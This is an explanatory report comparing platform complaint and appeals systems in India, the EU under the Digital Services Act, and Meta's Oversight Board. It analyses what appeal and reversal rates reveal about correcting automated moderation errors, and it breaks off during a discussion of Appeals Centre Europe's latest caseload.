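# Platform complaint and appeals systems and what they show about redress for AI harms

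## What redress is and how the three regimes are built

Online platforms decide which posts to remove, which accounts to suspend and which abuse reports to reject, and software makes many of these decisions. A platform complaint and appeals system is the set of procedures for challenging them. India and the European Union have each written such a system into law. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, set up its own, the Oversight Board, whose outside members rule on individual posts. Meta has promised to carry out those rulings. All three systems handle disputes over decisions that software makes in bulk, so their records are relevant to what people can do after an AI system refuses them a loan, cuts their benefits or produces a false statement about them.

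Redress means putting right a wrong done to a person, by reversing a decision, giving reasons, apologising or compensating. Platform systems mostly offer reversal and reasons. A user who wants money for lost sales generally has to go to court, and the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) expressly preserves the right to do so.

### One suspended account

Suppose a woman in Pune sells spices through Instagram. A program that scans for drug dealing misclassifies her photographs of powder in small plastic bags as evidence of it, and the platform automatically suspends her account. To respond usefully, she first needs a notice that gives the reasons. If she doesn't know that the suspension concerns drugs, she may use her one complaint to argue that her account wasn't hacked.

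Once she has the reasons for the suspension, she can make an internal complaint, which asks the company to reconsider its own decision. If the company stands by the suspension, she can seek external review, in which a body outside the company that is not a court reexamines the decision. The next level is a court, which can compel the company to act but may cost more than the shop earns.

Her platform acted when it should have left her alone. Platforms also fail to act when they should, for instance by leaving up a fake nude image after the woman it depicts has reported it. The two errors harm different people, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A platform that sets its software to remove more borderline material will catch more abuse, but it will also wrongly catch more spice sellers. Who may appeal therefore matters, because the company has a reason to leave posts up if only people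 whose posts came down can appeal, and to take posts down if only people who report them can.

### What to measure

The appeal rate is the share of decisions that the people affected challenge. The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer finds wrong. The implementation rate is the share of the reviewer's rulings that the company carries out. None of them means much alone, because they multiply. Write *a* for the appeal rate, *r* for the reversal rate, *i* for the implementation rate and *e* for the share of all the original decisions that were wrong. If the reviewer overturns only decisions that really were wrong, the share of errors that the system corrects is

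*a* × *r* × *i* / *e*.

If a platform suspends a million accounts and 5% of the suspensions are mistakes, 50,000 people are wrongly suspended. If 2% of all suspended account holders appeal, the reviewer reverses 40% of those suspensions, and the company carries out 90% of the reversals, then 7,200 people get their accounts back. The other 42,800 wrongly suspended people do not. The system corrects about 14% of the errors, even though the reviewer reverses 40% of the suspensions appealed.

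In practice, nobody outside the company knows *e*, and the reversal rate is a poor stand-in for it. People who appeal are not a random sample, since someone who really was selling drugs has less reason to appeal. The rate also depends on how reviewers count default decisions, which European reviewers sometimes issue in the user's favor when the platform does not supply the material needed for review. Counting these as reversals raises the rate even though the reviewer has found no additional mistakes.

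Capture is a reviewer's tendency to serve those who appoint it, pay it or send it cases. It can't be measured with a simple rate, and detecting it takes evidence about money and appointments as well as outcomes. An appeals system also cannot help the 42,800 people who never appealed. Systemic review can at least find them, because it examines a whole decision process through sampling, audits or studies of complaint patterns, instead of one case at a time.

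### India: a grievance officer, then a government committee

India's system is based on the Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, or the IT Rules. They apply to intermediaries, which are companies that store or transmit other people's material, from internet providers and search engines to social networks. Rule 3(2) requires each intermediary to publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer, who receives and resolves complaints. A user or a victim may complain about a breach of the rules or about any other matter concerning the service, and the second category covers the spice seller's suspension. The officer must acknowledge her complaint within 24 hours.

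The officer's deadline for resolving a complaint depends on its subject. Until February 2026 the general limit was 15 days. The officer had 72 hours to resolve a request to remove prohibited material, such as a post harmful to a child or a patent falsehood, unless the objection rested on ownership, intellectual property or a general breach of the law, in which case the 15-day limit applied. The limit was 24 hours for nude or sexual images and for impersonation, including morphed pictures, when the person concerned or someone acting for them complained.

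The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology then cut all three limits in an amendment that mainly concerns AI-generated content. Since 20 February 2026, officers have had 7 days for general complaints, 36 hours for the removal requests that previously had a 72-hour limit, and 2 hours for intimate or impersonating content (Bar and Bench, 2026). Platforms must also obey government and court orders within 3 hours, down from 36, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Descriptions of the regime from before that date give the old figures; a Press Information Bureau (2025) release from December, for example, gives the 24-hour limit.

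The short time limits all apply to requests to take something down. The seller wants her content restored, so she can wait up to seven days. The sanction also favors removal. A platform that neglects its duties under the rules can lose its exemption from liability for what users post, as the Grievance Appellate Committee explains in its public guidance, and that threat is strongest for material still online. The rules permit platforms to develop safeguards against misuse of the complaint route by users, but two hours is very little time to tell an honest complaint about an image from a malicious one.

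Rule 4 adds duties for significant social media intermediaries, which are platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India. Under Rule 4(6), they must give each complaint a ticket number so that the complainant can follow it and, "to the extent reasonable", give reasons for what they did or did not do. When a platform removes material on its own initiative, Rule 4(8) requires it to notify the user and explain its grounds beforehand, and then to give the user an adequate opportunity to dispute the removal and ask for the material back. The resident grievance officer oversees those disputes. On paper this is a strong right, and its requirement of prior notice goes further than anything in Europe. But Rule 4(8) covers removing or disabling access to "information, data or communication link", and it does not mention accounts. The seller would have to argue that by suspending her account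 the platform disabled access to everything she had posted.

Government takedown orders follow a separate track with weaker notice. The IT Rules do not require anyone to tell the user about such an order, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). That explainer was published in October 2026, after a High Court held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice. To address this gap, the ministry issued an advisory on 2 December 2026 calling on platforms to share takedown notices with the users concerned and to state the action taken and the alleged violation, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which gives the central government a separate power to block online content. The advisory's legal weight is also uncertain,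 because a rule that would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's advisories was still a proposal in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

In October 2022 the government added Rule 3A, which introduced external review by one or more Grievance Appellate Committees (GACs). The central government appoints each committee's chairperson and two whole-time members, and it began with three committees. Anyone dissatisfied with a grievance officer's decision may appeal within 30 days of receiving it, as may anyone whose complaint the officer has not resolved in time. The whole procedure is online. The committee may call on outside experts and must "make an endeavour" to finish within 30 calendar days, though this deadline is not binding.

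Under Rule 3A, a user who gets no answer can appeal once the grievance officer's deadline has passed, which since February 2026 has been seven days for a general complaint. The Grievance Appellate Committee, however, tells users on its home page to come only after 30 days without a response. A user who follows that instruction gives a silent platform about three extra weeks. The committees do not take cases of financial fraud or cybercrime, which the site refers to a police helpline and portal. They also do not hear direct appeals against government orders, since users can appeal only a grievance officer's decision.

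Rule 3A(7) requires the intermediary to comply with every order of the committee and to post a report of its compliance on its own website. The order itself appears on the committee's portal, where the appellant logs in to read it. Outsiders can therefore rely on the intermediary's duty to report compliance, but they have no public series of reasoned orders from which to learn how the committees decide.

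### The European Union: reasons for every restriction and a choice of reviewers

If the shop were in Lyon, the Digital Services Act would apply, which starts at an earlier step than the Indian rules do, with the notice. Article 17 requires any company that hosts users' material to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments, or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must give the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether the company used automated means to detect the content or make the decision, so the seller would learn that software flagged her photographs. The company must send the statement by the time the restriction takes effect, but it need not warn her beforehand. The duty does not cover deceptive high-volume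 commercial content (bulk spam).

Article 20 governs internal complaints. Users have at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, and people whose reports of illegal content the platform rejected have the same right. If the complaint shows that the content was lawful and within the platform's terms, or that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must send a reasoned answer that mentions the remaining routes for redress. Article 20(6) is the most important clause for automated decisions. It requires suitably qualified people to oversee the platform's answers to complaints, and the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

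That clause applies only to the complaint, so a platform may suspend the seller by software alone as long as it does not also reject her complaint that way. The text sets no minimum time or standard for the staff's review, so an employee who approves the software's recommendation after a few seconds has arguably supervised it. It also sets no fixed deadline for an answer, only a duty to handle complaints in a timely manner. India, by contrast, set a hard limit of seven days but was vaguer about who must look at the case.

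Article 21 lets users seek external review from any dispute settlement body, public or private, that a national regulator has certified for that type of dispute. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, certified between July 2024 and November 2025. A certificate is valid across the Union for up to five years, but it may limit the body to particular platforms, subjects or languages. The seller could choose User Rights, certified in Germany, or Appeals Centre Europe, certified in Ireland, both of which cover Instagram and work in French. The wording of Article 21 does not require her to finish the internal complaint first.

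The user pays the dispute settlement body nothing or a nominal fee. If the body finds for her, the platform pays all the body's fees and must refund her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she covers the platform's costs only if she acted in manifest bad faith. The body should decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or within 180 in highly complex disputes. It cannot impose a settlement, so neither side has to accept the result. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith, and may refuse a dispute only if one over the same content and grounds has already been resolved. The user can go to a national court at any stage.

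Because the rulings are not binding, the share that platforms implement matters more in Europe than anywhere else. Article 24 requires platforms to report it, along with the number of disputes that went to these bodies, their outcomes and the median time they took. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database that the Commission runs. The bodies report every year to the regulator that certified them, which publishes an assessment every two years. No provision requires the bodies to publish individual decisions. Small firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are exempt from the duties on internal complaints and dispute settlement but must still give reasons under Article 17.

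### Meta's Oversight Board: a few cases, decided in full

The Oversight Board's authority comes from a charter and bylaws rather than a statute, and Meta funds it through a trust. Under the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), either the person who posted something or a person who reported it to Meta may ask for review. They must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then have 15 days to ask. They also need an active Facebook or Instagram account, which is a problem for someone whose only account Meta has just suspended.

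The seller has a larger problem, because the Oversight Board's bylaws cover only disputes over single posts, photos, videos and comments. Under the bylaws, users might be able to appeal decisions on groups, pages and profiles in future. The bylaws exclude messages, spam, Marketplace listings, intellectual property reports and decisions that Meta took under a legal obligation, along with everything on WhatsApp and Messenger. The Board has since moved beyond single posts, publishing its first decision on a disabled account on 4 June 2026. According to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, the Board upheld the permanent ban but devoted most of its attention to transparency, due process and appeals. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reported that the Board set out principles for both Meta and rival companies.

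Even an eligible appellant has no right to a ruling. A case selection committee of Board members has up to 90 days to choose cases by majority vote, using criteria such as importance and value as precedent. Meta can also refer cases, which the Board may decline. A panel of five takes each standard case, with at least one member from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel's draft goes to the whole Board, which can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. The Board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing the selection. Expedited cases, for urgent real-world danger, take at most 30 days. If Meta admits its mistake after the Board has selected a post, the Board can issue a shorter summary decision. Under the two 90-day limits, a user with a standard case could wait about six months. Most appellants will hear only that the Board did not select their case.

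The panel works largely from a file that Meta prepares, containing the post, the history of the decision and the company's policy reasons. The Board can ask for more, but under Meta's *Data Policy for the Oversight Board's data processing activities* (2026), the company hands over additional information only if it judges it relevant and necessary. Meta therefore has some control over the evidence used to review its own decisions.

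The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes standard, summary and expedited decisions as binding, and the bylaws give Meta seven days to restore or remove the post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and act on them if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. Policy recommendations are not binding, and Meta owes only a public response to them within 60 days, so implementation rates for rulings and recommendations measure different things. The Board publishes every final decision on its website with reasons, including any dissent, but withholds the panel members' names.

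The table compares only the external reviewers. Users in India or the EU will usually have gone through the company's own process first, and users who appeal to the Board must have done so.

| | India: Grievance Appellate Committee | EU: dispute settlement body | Meta: Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone dissatisfied with a grievance officer's decision, or whose complaint the officer left unresolved past the deadline | Users whose post or account the platform restricted, and people whose reports it rejected | The person who posted or reported the content, after exhausting Meta's appeals |
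| Who decides | A chairperson and two members, all government appointees | A certified body that the user chooses | A panel of five Board members, if a committee selects the case |
| Who pays | The government; the rules set no fee for users | Mainly the platform; the user pays nothing or a nominal fee | Meta, through a trust |
| Deadline | 30 days to appeal; target of 30 days to decide | 90 days to decide, or 180 in highly complex disputes | 15 days to appeal; up to 90 days to select; target of 90 more to decide |
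| Binding force | The platform must comply | None, though the platform must engage in good faith | Rulings on posts bind Meta unless compliance could break the law; recommendations do not |
| Publication of decisions | The appellant sees the order by logging in; the platform posts a compliance report | No duty to publish individual decisions; annual reports to the regulator | Full written decisions on the Board's website |

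## Platforms' own counts of complaints and reversals

Most disputes over platform decisions never reach those outside reviewers. The company that made the decision reviews it again and counts the results itself. The largest such count comes from the EU. In about two years under the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

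Fifty million reversals is a lot of redress, and most of it presumably went to people who would never have gone to court over a deleted post. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, so a successful complaint usually means that the company thinks it misapplied its own policy. A user who objects to the policy itself has little to gain from complaining.

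The Commission published the 30% figure without a breakdown by platform. It also did not explain how it treated the millions of complaints whose outcomes platforms did not disclose.

### Six months of European reports

Until recently, each company reported in its own format. A European Commission regulation in force since July 2025 prescribes a single machine-readable template, which very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must fill in twice a year. The first reports cover July to December 2025 and were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

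*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post by Maynard on a personal website, totals the complaint figures from that round. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 17.7 million of them (39.1%). Without TikTok, the largest of these platforms, the rate is 35.5%.

Maynard's table is one person's tabulation, so it needs checking. Multiplying each service's complaints by its reversal rate gives 16.2 million reversals out of 41.2 million complaints, or 39.3%. The rate holds up, but the headline total of 45.3 million complaints deserves more caution because it is 4.1 million higher than the table's total. Smaller services that the table omits can't easily account for the difference. The table runs in descending order and ends with Snapchat's 130,767 complaints, so it would take at least 32 more services of that size,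 and Maynard's dashboard of the same reporting round covers only 33 services altogether.

The rates for individual services are so far apart that the average describes almost none of them.

| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Reversed wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.51 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.26 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.43 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.41 million | 46.2% |
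| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.01 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.82 million | Not disclosed |

Maynard puts the reversal rate for large social platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, between 30% and 46%. Shopping services reverse far more, which Maynard attributes to the many product listings they take down and then restore on a second look. The counts are also consistent with sellers correcting a listing or supplying a missing document before they complain, in which case the first decision may have been right when the company made it.

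Google Search received more complaints than any other service and published no outcomes. The reversal rate across all the complaints would fall to 28% if Google rejected all 17.8 million, and rise to 56% if it upheld them all. The Commission's 30% figure is near the bottom of that range, but it covers a longer period and perhaps a different set of complaints, so the increase from 30% to 39% is not evidence that platforms have begun to reverse their decisions more often.

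Companies also revise these reports. Snap, which owns Snapchat, released its report for the period on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). The next reports cover January to June 2026. TikTok published its report in August, according to Social Media Today, and so did Apple.

### India's monthly reports

India's IT Rules require the largest platforms to publish monthly compliance reports. In 2021, the government gave extracts from the first reports to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, and the Indian outlet BOOM reported them.

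| Platform | Period in 2021 | Complaints received | Action the platform reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 15 May–15 June | 646 | Responded to all |
| Instagram | 15 May–15 June | 36 | Responded to all |
| WhatsApp | 15 May–15 June | 345 | Acted against 63 accounts |
| Twitter | 26 May–25 June | 38 | Acted against 133 web addresses |
| Koo, an Indian microblogging service | June | 5,502 posts reported | Removed 1,253; warned about, blurred or otherwise marked 4,249 |
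| YouTube | April | 27,762 | 59,350 removals |

The companies' figures cannot be added together or compared because each company chose its own unit. Dividing actions by complaints gives 18% for WhatsApp but 350% for Twitter, where one complaint can list several web addresses. YouTube removed about two items per complaint. Facebook and Instagram reported only that they had responded to complaints, and a response could be a refusal.

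The Indian extracts also measure something different from the European counts. An Indian grievance may be a first request to take something down or a challenge to a decision the platform has already made. The extracts do not separate the two, so they cannot be used to calculate a reversal rate. A user like the spice seller, who wants her account back, is counted in the same total as someone reporting an abusive photograph. The extracts date from the first weeks of the rules, before the Grievance Appellate Committees existed, and are no guide to volumes in 2026.

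### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate only loosely approximates a platform's error rate, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate".

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions, each about a different person, and gets 5% of them wrong. Of the 50,000 people wronged, one in ten appeals, for a total of 5,000 appeals. Of the 950,000 people treated correctly, one in a hundred appeals anyway, out of hope or because they misread the rule, which adds 9,500. A perfect reviewer goes through all 14,500 appeals, reverses the 5,000 wrong decisions and upholds the rest. The reversal rate is 34%, almost seven times the error rate, and the other 45,000 wrong decisions remain in place because no one appealed them.

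The relation can be written down. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *p* the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, *q* the share of correctly treated people who appeal, and *r* the reversal rate. With a perfect reviewer,

*r* / (1 − *r*) = (*p* / *q*) × *e* / (1 − *e*).

The left side is the number of reversals for each decision upheld. The right side is the number of errors for each correct decision, multiplied by how many times more likely a wronged person is to appeal than anyone else. That multiplier is ten in the example. The reversal rate depends on it as much as on the errors, and nobody outside the company knows it. The European platforms' reversal rate of 39.1% would mean that 39% of all decisions were wrong if wronged users were no more likely to appeal than others, 6% if they were ten times as likely, and 0.6% if they were a hundred times as likely.

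Reviewers also miss some bad decisions, which lowers the reversal rate. If hurried reviewers in the example catch only half of the bad decisions, the platform reverses 2,500 of 14,500 appeals, or 17%. It would then appear to make half as many mistakes as an identical platform that reviews appeals carefully.

YouTube's figures are an example of how little can be learned from a change in the reversal rate. Meyer and Pershan (2022), reviewing the appeal systems of four platforms for the research group EU DisinfoLab, reported that YouTube removed 3,754,215 videos between October and December 2021, received 213,346 appeals (5.7% of removals) and reinstated 43,331 videos (20.3% of appeals). In the EU in late 2025, the reversal rate was 9.6%. YouTube may have become more accurate, more people with hopeless cases may have appealed, or its reviewers may have become stricter. The two counts also cover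 different kinds of decision, so there may have been no real change.

### Testing the counts against other figures

In their harmonised reports, platforms must also estimate the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of the items it acted on that broke the rules. This should indicate how often it makes errors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these estimates for eight social platforms, along with the number of measures that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms. For three of the eight, those figures can be compared with Maynard's complaint counts for the same six months. The last column below assumes that the reported precision held for every measure, including those that people took.

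| | Measures taken | Complaints as a share of measures | Decisions reversed | Wrong decisions implied by reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 6.0% | 7.1 million | 6.2 million |
| YouTube, without advertising | 30.0 million | 23.4% | 0.67 million | 4.1 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7% | 0.015 million | 1.2 million |

The figures in TikTok's row are inconsistent. The company reports 97.6% precision, which implies 6.2 million wrong decisions, yet it reversed 7.1 million after complaints alone. The precision estimate may be too high. Some complaints may also come from people whose reports TikTok rejected, and these should not be counted among the measures. Or reviewers may reverse some correct decisions out of leniency. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

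YouTube has one of the lowest reversal rates in Maynard's table, but also the lowest precision of the eight platforms, at 86%. By these figures, its complaint system corrected at most about a sixth of its errors. The share would be smaller if the complaint total includes advertisers, because YouTube took another 48 million measures against advertisements. Snapchat's system corrected little more than 1% of its errors. If reversal rates were treated as error rates, both platforms would rank among the most accurate in Europe.

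The number of moderation measures that platforms report is also in doubt. The reports should match the statements of reasons in the European Commission's public database, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 169 million matching records for TikTok and 0.69 million for Snapchat, fewer than the platforms had reported. Using the database counts as denominators raises TikTok's appeal rate from 6% to 9% and Snapchat's from 0.7% to 19%. X had sent no matching records. The data from all eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

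On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met the large platforms and national regulators to discuss the quality of the data and the inconsistencies between the two sources, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Who never complained

Complaint counts cover only people who complained, and at some companies very few do. Rijo (2026), in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, reports from the company's filing that between January and June 2026 Apple closed 3.6 million accounts connected with its App Store and received 370 complaints about closures, roughly one for every 9,800. Apple reversed eight closures. It also received 828 complaints about removals or reduced visibility, and reversed 236 of those decisions fully and 32 partly.

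Apple attributes nearly 99% of its measures to scams and fraud, and fraudsters have little reason to appeal, which may explain why so few people did. But if only one closure in a thousand were a mistake, about 3,600 people would have wrongly lost their accounts, and eight got them back. The count would be just as low if honest customers did not know they could complain or gave up partway through.

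Platforms' counts show even less about people who report other users' posts. In 2022, Meyer and Pershan found no way for them to appeal on YouTube or Twitter if the platform did nothing. The Digital Services Act has since given them that right, but they can use it only if they learn what happened to their report. The consultancy KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of the annual audits that the Act requires of very large platforms and search engines. Of these, 43% carry a negative opinion on the duty to tell people who report illegal content about the decision and their options for redress, up from 15% a year earlier. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, its platform Tumblr received 161 appeals over past reports in the first half of 2025. Automattic classed 159 as invalid and rejected the other two.

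The Act also lets platforms suspend users from complaining if they keep filing manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports. YouTube decided about 7 million complaints in the same months, so the practice is significant there. Many of the suspended users may well have been spamming the system, but the figures don't show whether they were. KPMG found that when some auditors asked for evidence that suspensions were decided carefully and case by case, the platforms could not supply it.

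### How carefully and how soon

The reports count each review once, whether the reviewer glanced at the post or read the whole thread. On Facebook and Instagram, reviewers had little information from the users who appealed. The European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that these users could not explain their appeals or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). For example, someone trying to prove that a Facebook page was hers could not attach a document.

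That finding affects how to interpret the Meta figures. If Meta reversed at least 30% of the decisions that users contested in late 2025, it presumably did so by reviewing the same material without new information, which suggests that many of the first decisions were hasty. Complaints that depend on context, such as that a post was a joke between friends or that a seller had a licence to sell medicines, would have had much less chance of success. The reversal rate could rise once users can explain themselves, and that rise would be a sign of better review.

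Meta has promised to add a text box and accept up to three files with each complaint. The Commission made the promise binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission told the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing this part of its case does not mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and how much of the work it will automate. Her group has documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries, and she describes the account holders' attempts at redress as largely unsuccessful. People tend to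 contact such a group after an appeal has failed, so her cases can't show how often appeals succeed. The platforms' totals count these users only as rejected complaints, if at all.

Auditors most often criticize platforms for lateness. KPMG found that 24% of the audits gave a negative opinion on the duty to inform complainants of the outcome, up from 15%, mostly because platforms took too long to handle complaints or pass on the result. Apple took a median of 503 hours, or three weeks, to handle complaints about closed accounts. It also handles complaints from app developers under a separate EU law that protects businesses selling through platforms. In the year to July 2025, it handled 48 of these in an average of about four days and reversed five decisions, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

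A shop suspended for three weeks instead of four days can lose a season's sales, but platforms count both reversals the same way. The Digital Services Act sets no clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions, and Dimitratou is asking the Commission to make Meta set them.

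## Case statistics from Europe's dispute settlement bodies

If a platform rejects a complaint, the user can take the decision to a dispute settlement body. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) counted eleven certified bodies in September 2026. The bodies' case records show how often they disagreed with the platform, and sometimes what the platform did next.

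### A case from start to finish

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia sent a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin with the largest published caseload. Facebook had removed one of the photographer's artistic nudes even though a blur covered both nipples, in line with Meta's rules.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, users submit disputes through a free online form, and staff check whether each one is eligible. The Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It doesn't take disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright or child sexual abuse material. It judges posts against the platform's rules and leaves questions of illegality to other bodies. If a dispute is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the material, which may be a post that the platform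 removed or left up, or the last post that led it to suspend an account.

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. When the user wants someone else's post taken down, reviewers can also open the link and judge the post without the platform's help, which they can't do if the platform has already removed it.

Meta did send the photograph. The reviewers found that Meta should have left it up, and they recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer brought the case to the Centre.

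Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a ruling. Its first *Transparency Report* (2025) gave a lower average of 19 days for disputes received in August 2025. But the report counted rulings only up to the end of that month, so the average left out any dispute that took longer than 31 days.

### Two reversal rates from the same rulings

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had made 10,285 rulings. Reviewers examined the material in 2,907 of these, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

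Reviewers disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases they could examine (1,714 of 2,907). Counting default decisions as reversals raises the rate to 88% (9,092 of 10,285), but only the 59% figure is evidence about the quality of the platforms' decisions. A platform that sent nothing would have a reversal rate of 100% if defaults were counted, however good its moderation was.

The Centre's first report led with the finding that it had overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of its rulings, but two-thirds of those reversals were default decisions. In the cases that reviewers examined, the reversal rate was about 52%. The rate for all the bodies in the first half of 2025 was also 52%, based on more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to European Commission figures that Isalia Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe.

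The table covers April 2025 to March 2026. The number of default decisions on suspensions is the total minus the other two types, so it includes a few disputes over pages and groups.

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Cases reviewed | Reversal rate, reviewed cases | Reversal rate if defaults count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Over 5,000 | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | About 98% |
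| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 84% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's content | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 75% |

Counting the defaults turns the ranking upside down. Suspensions look like the platforms' worst decisions if defaults count and their best if they don't.

### Whose disputes reached a reviewer

The average overturn rate of 59% also depends on who sends in disputes. Almost half of the reviewed cases (1,433) concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Reviewers overturned 70% of those decisions and 48% of the decisions in the other cases.

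Three organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third of the total. Reviewers sided with digiQ, a Slovak group, in 84% of its cases, with the Polish association Never Again in 64%, and with the Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium in 67%. Such groups choose which posts to dispute, and some do so partly to build data sets for campaigns. Their success rates therefore do not measure how often platforms mishandle hate speech reports in general.

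The case statistics are good evidence of particular gaps. The vast majority of digiQ's disputes concerned Slovak-language posts that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. Thousands of separate complaints from Slovak users might never have revealed that pattern. The Centre passed the three groups' cases to the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators, for their report on systemic risks.

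For restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, platforms instead erred by removing too much. Reviewers overturned 65 of the 100 removals they examined, but none of the 19 refusals to remove. The case of the seller in Pune whose spices a program mistook for drugs would fall in this category if she lived in the EU and the platform had removed only her posts.

Differences between platforms were smaller. For removals, reviewers overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions, 49% of TikTok's and 47% of Instagram's. For posts left up, the rates were 71% for Instagram, 63% for TikTok, 55% for Facebook and 53% for YouTube.

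### Five thousand suspended accounts

The platform had suspended the seller's whole account, and the system hardly works for suspensions. The Centre began taking suspension disputes in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, of which more than 5,000 were eligible, but it had reviewed the material in fewer than 150. Meta accounted for more than 4,600 of the eligible disputes and sent the relevant post in fewer than 100 of them.

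Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even though the user has supplied all the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send the short biography from the user's profile, which is of little use. In other cases they argue that repeated rule-breaking falls outside Article 21.

A few cases went as the law intended. In March 2025, a Romanian user asked the Centre to review TikTok's suspension of an account for hate speech. TikTok supplied the video, reviewers found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reinstated the account. In another case, a Dutch user had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. TikTok supplied that post too, and the user lost because the reviewers agreed with TikTok that it promoted violence.

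Default decisions don't distinguish the Romanian user from the Dutch one. If the reviewed suspensions were typical, about 1,750 of the 5,000 people who won by default had lost their accounts wrongly and 3,250 rightly, but all of them received the same ruling. The reviewed cases may well not be typical, since a platform can probably find the offending post more easily when the violation is clear. A default decision is a weak victory for someone like the seller, because no one has looked at her photographs and she has no finding to show the platform or a court.

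In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, reports that two-thirds of the eligible disputes from individual users concern suspensions. Individuals mostly want their accounts back and nearly always get a default decision, while organisations, which mostly want posts taken down, often get a real review.

### The latest year

The Centre published its third report on 17 November 2026, covering October 2025 to September 2026. It received 43,000 disputes in that year and more than 65,000 since it opened in November 2024, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It has more than doubled its review team to cope. The Centre had received at most 3,173 disputes in any month up to March 2026, so at least about 24,000 of the 43,000 must have arrived between April and September, as many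 as in the whole previous reporting year.

The Centre initially judged more than 19,600 of these disputes eligible, and reviewers could inspect the content in nearly 5,000 rulings, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). That is about a quarter of the eligible disputes, barely up from 23% in the earlier report.

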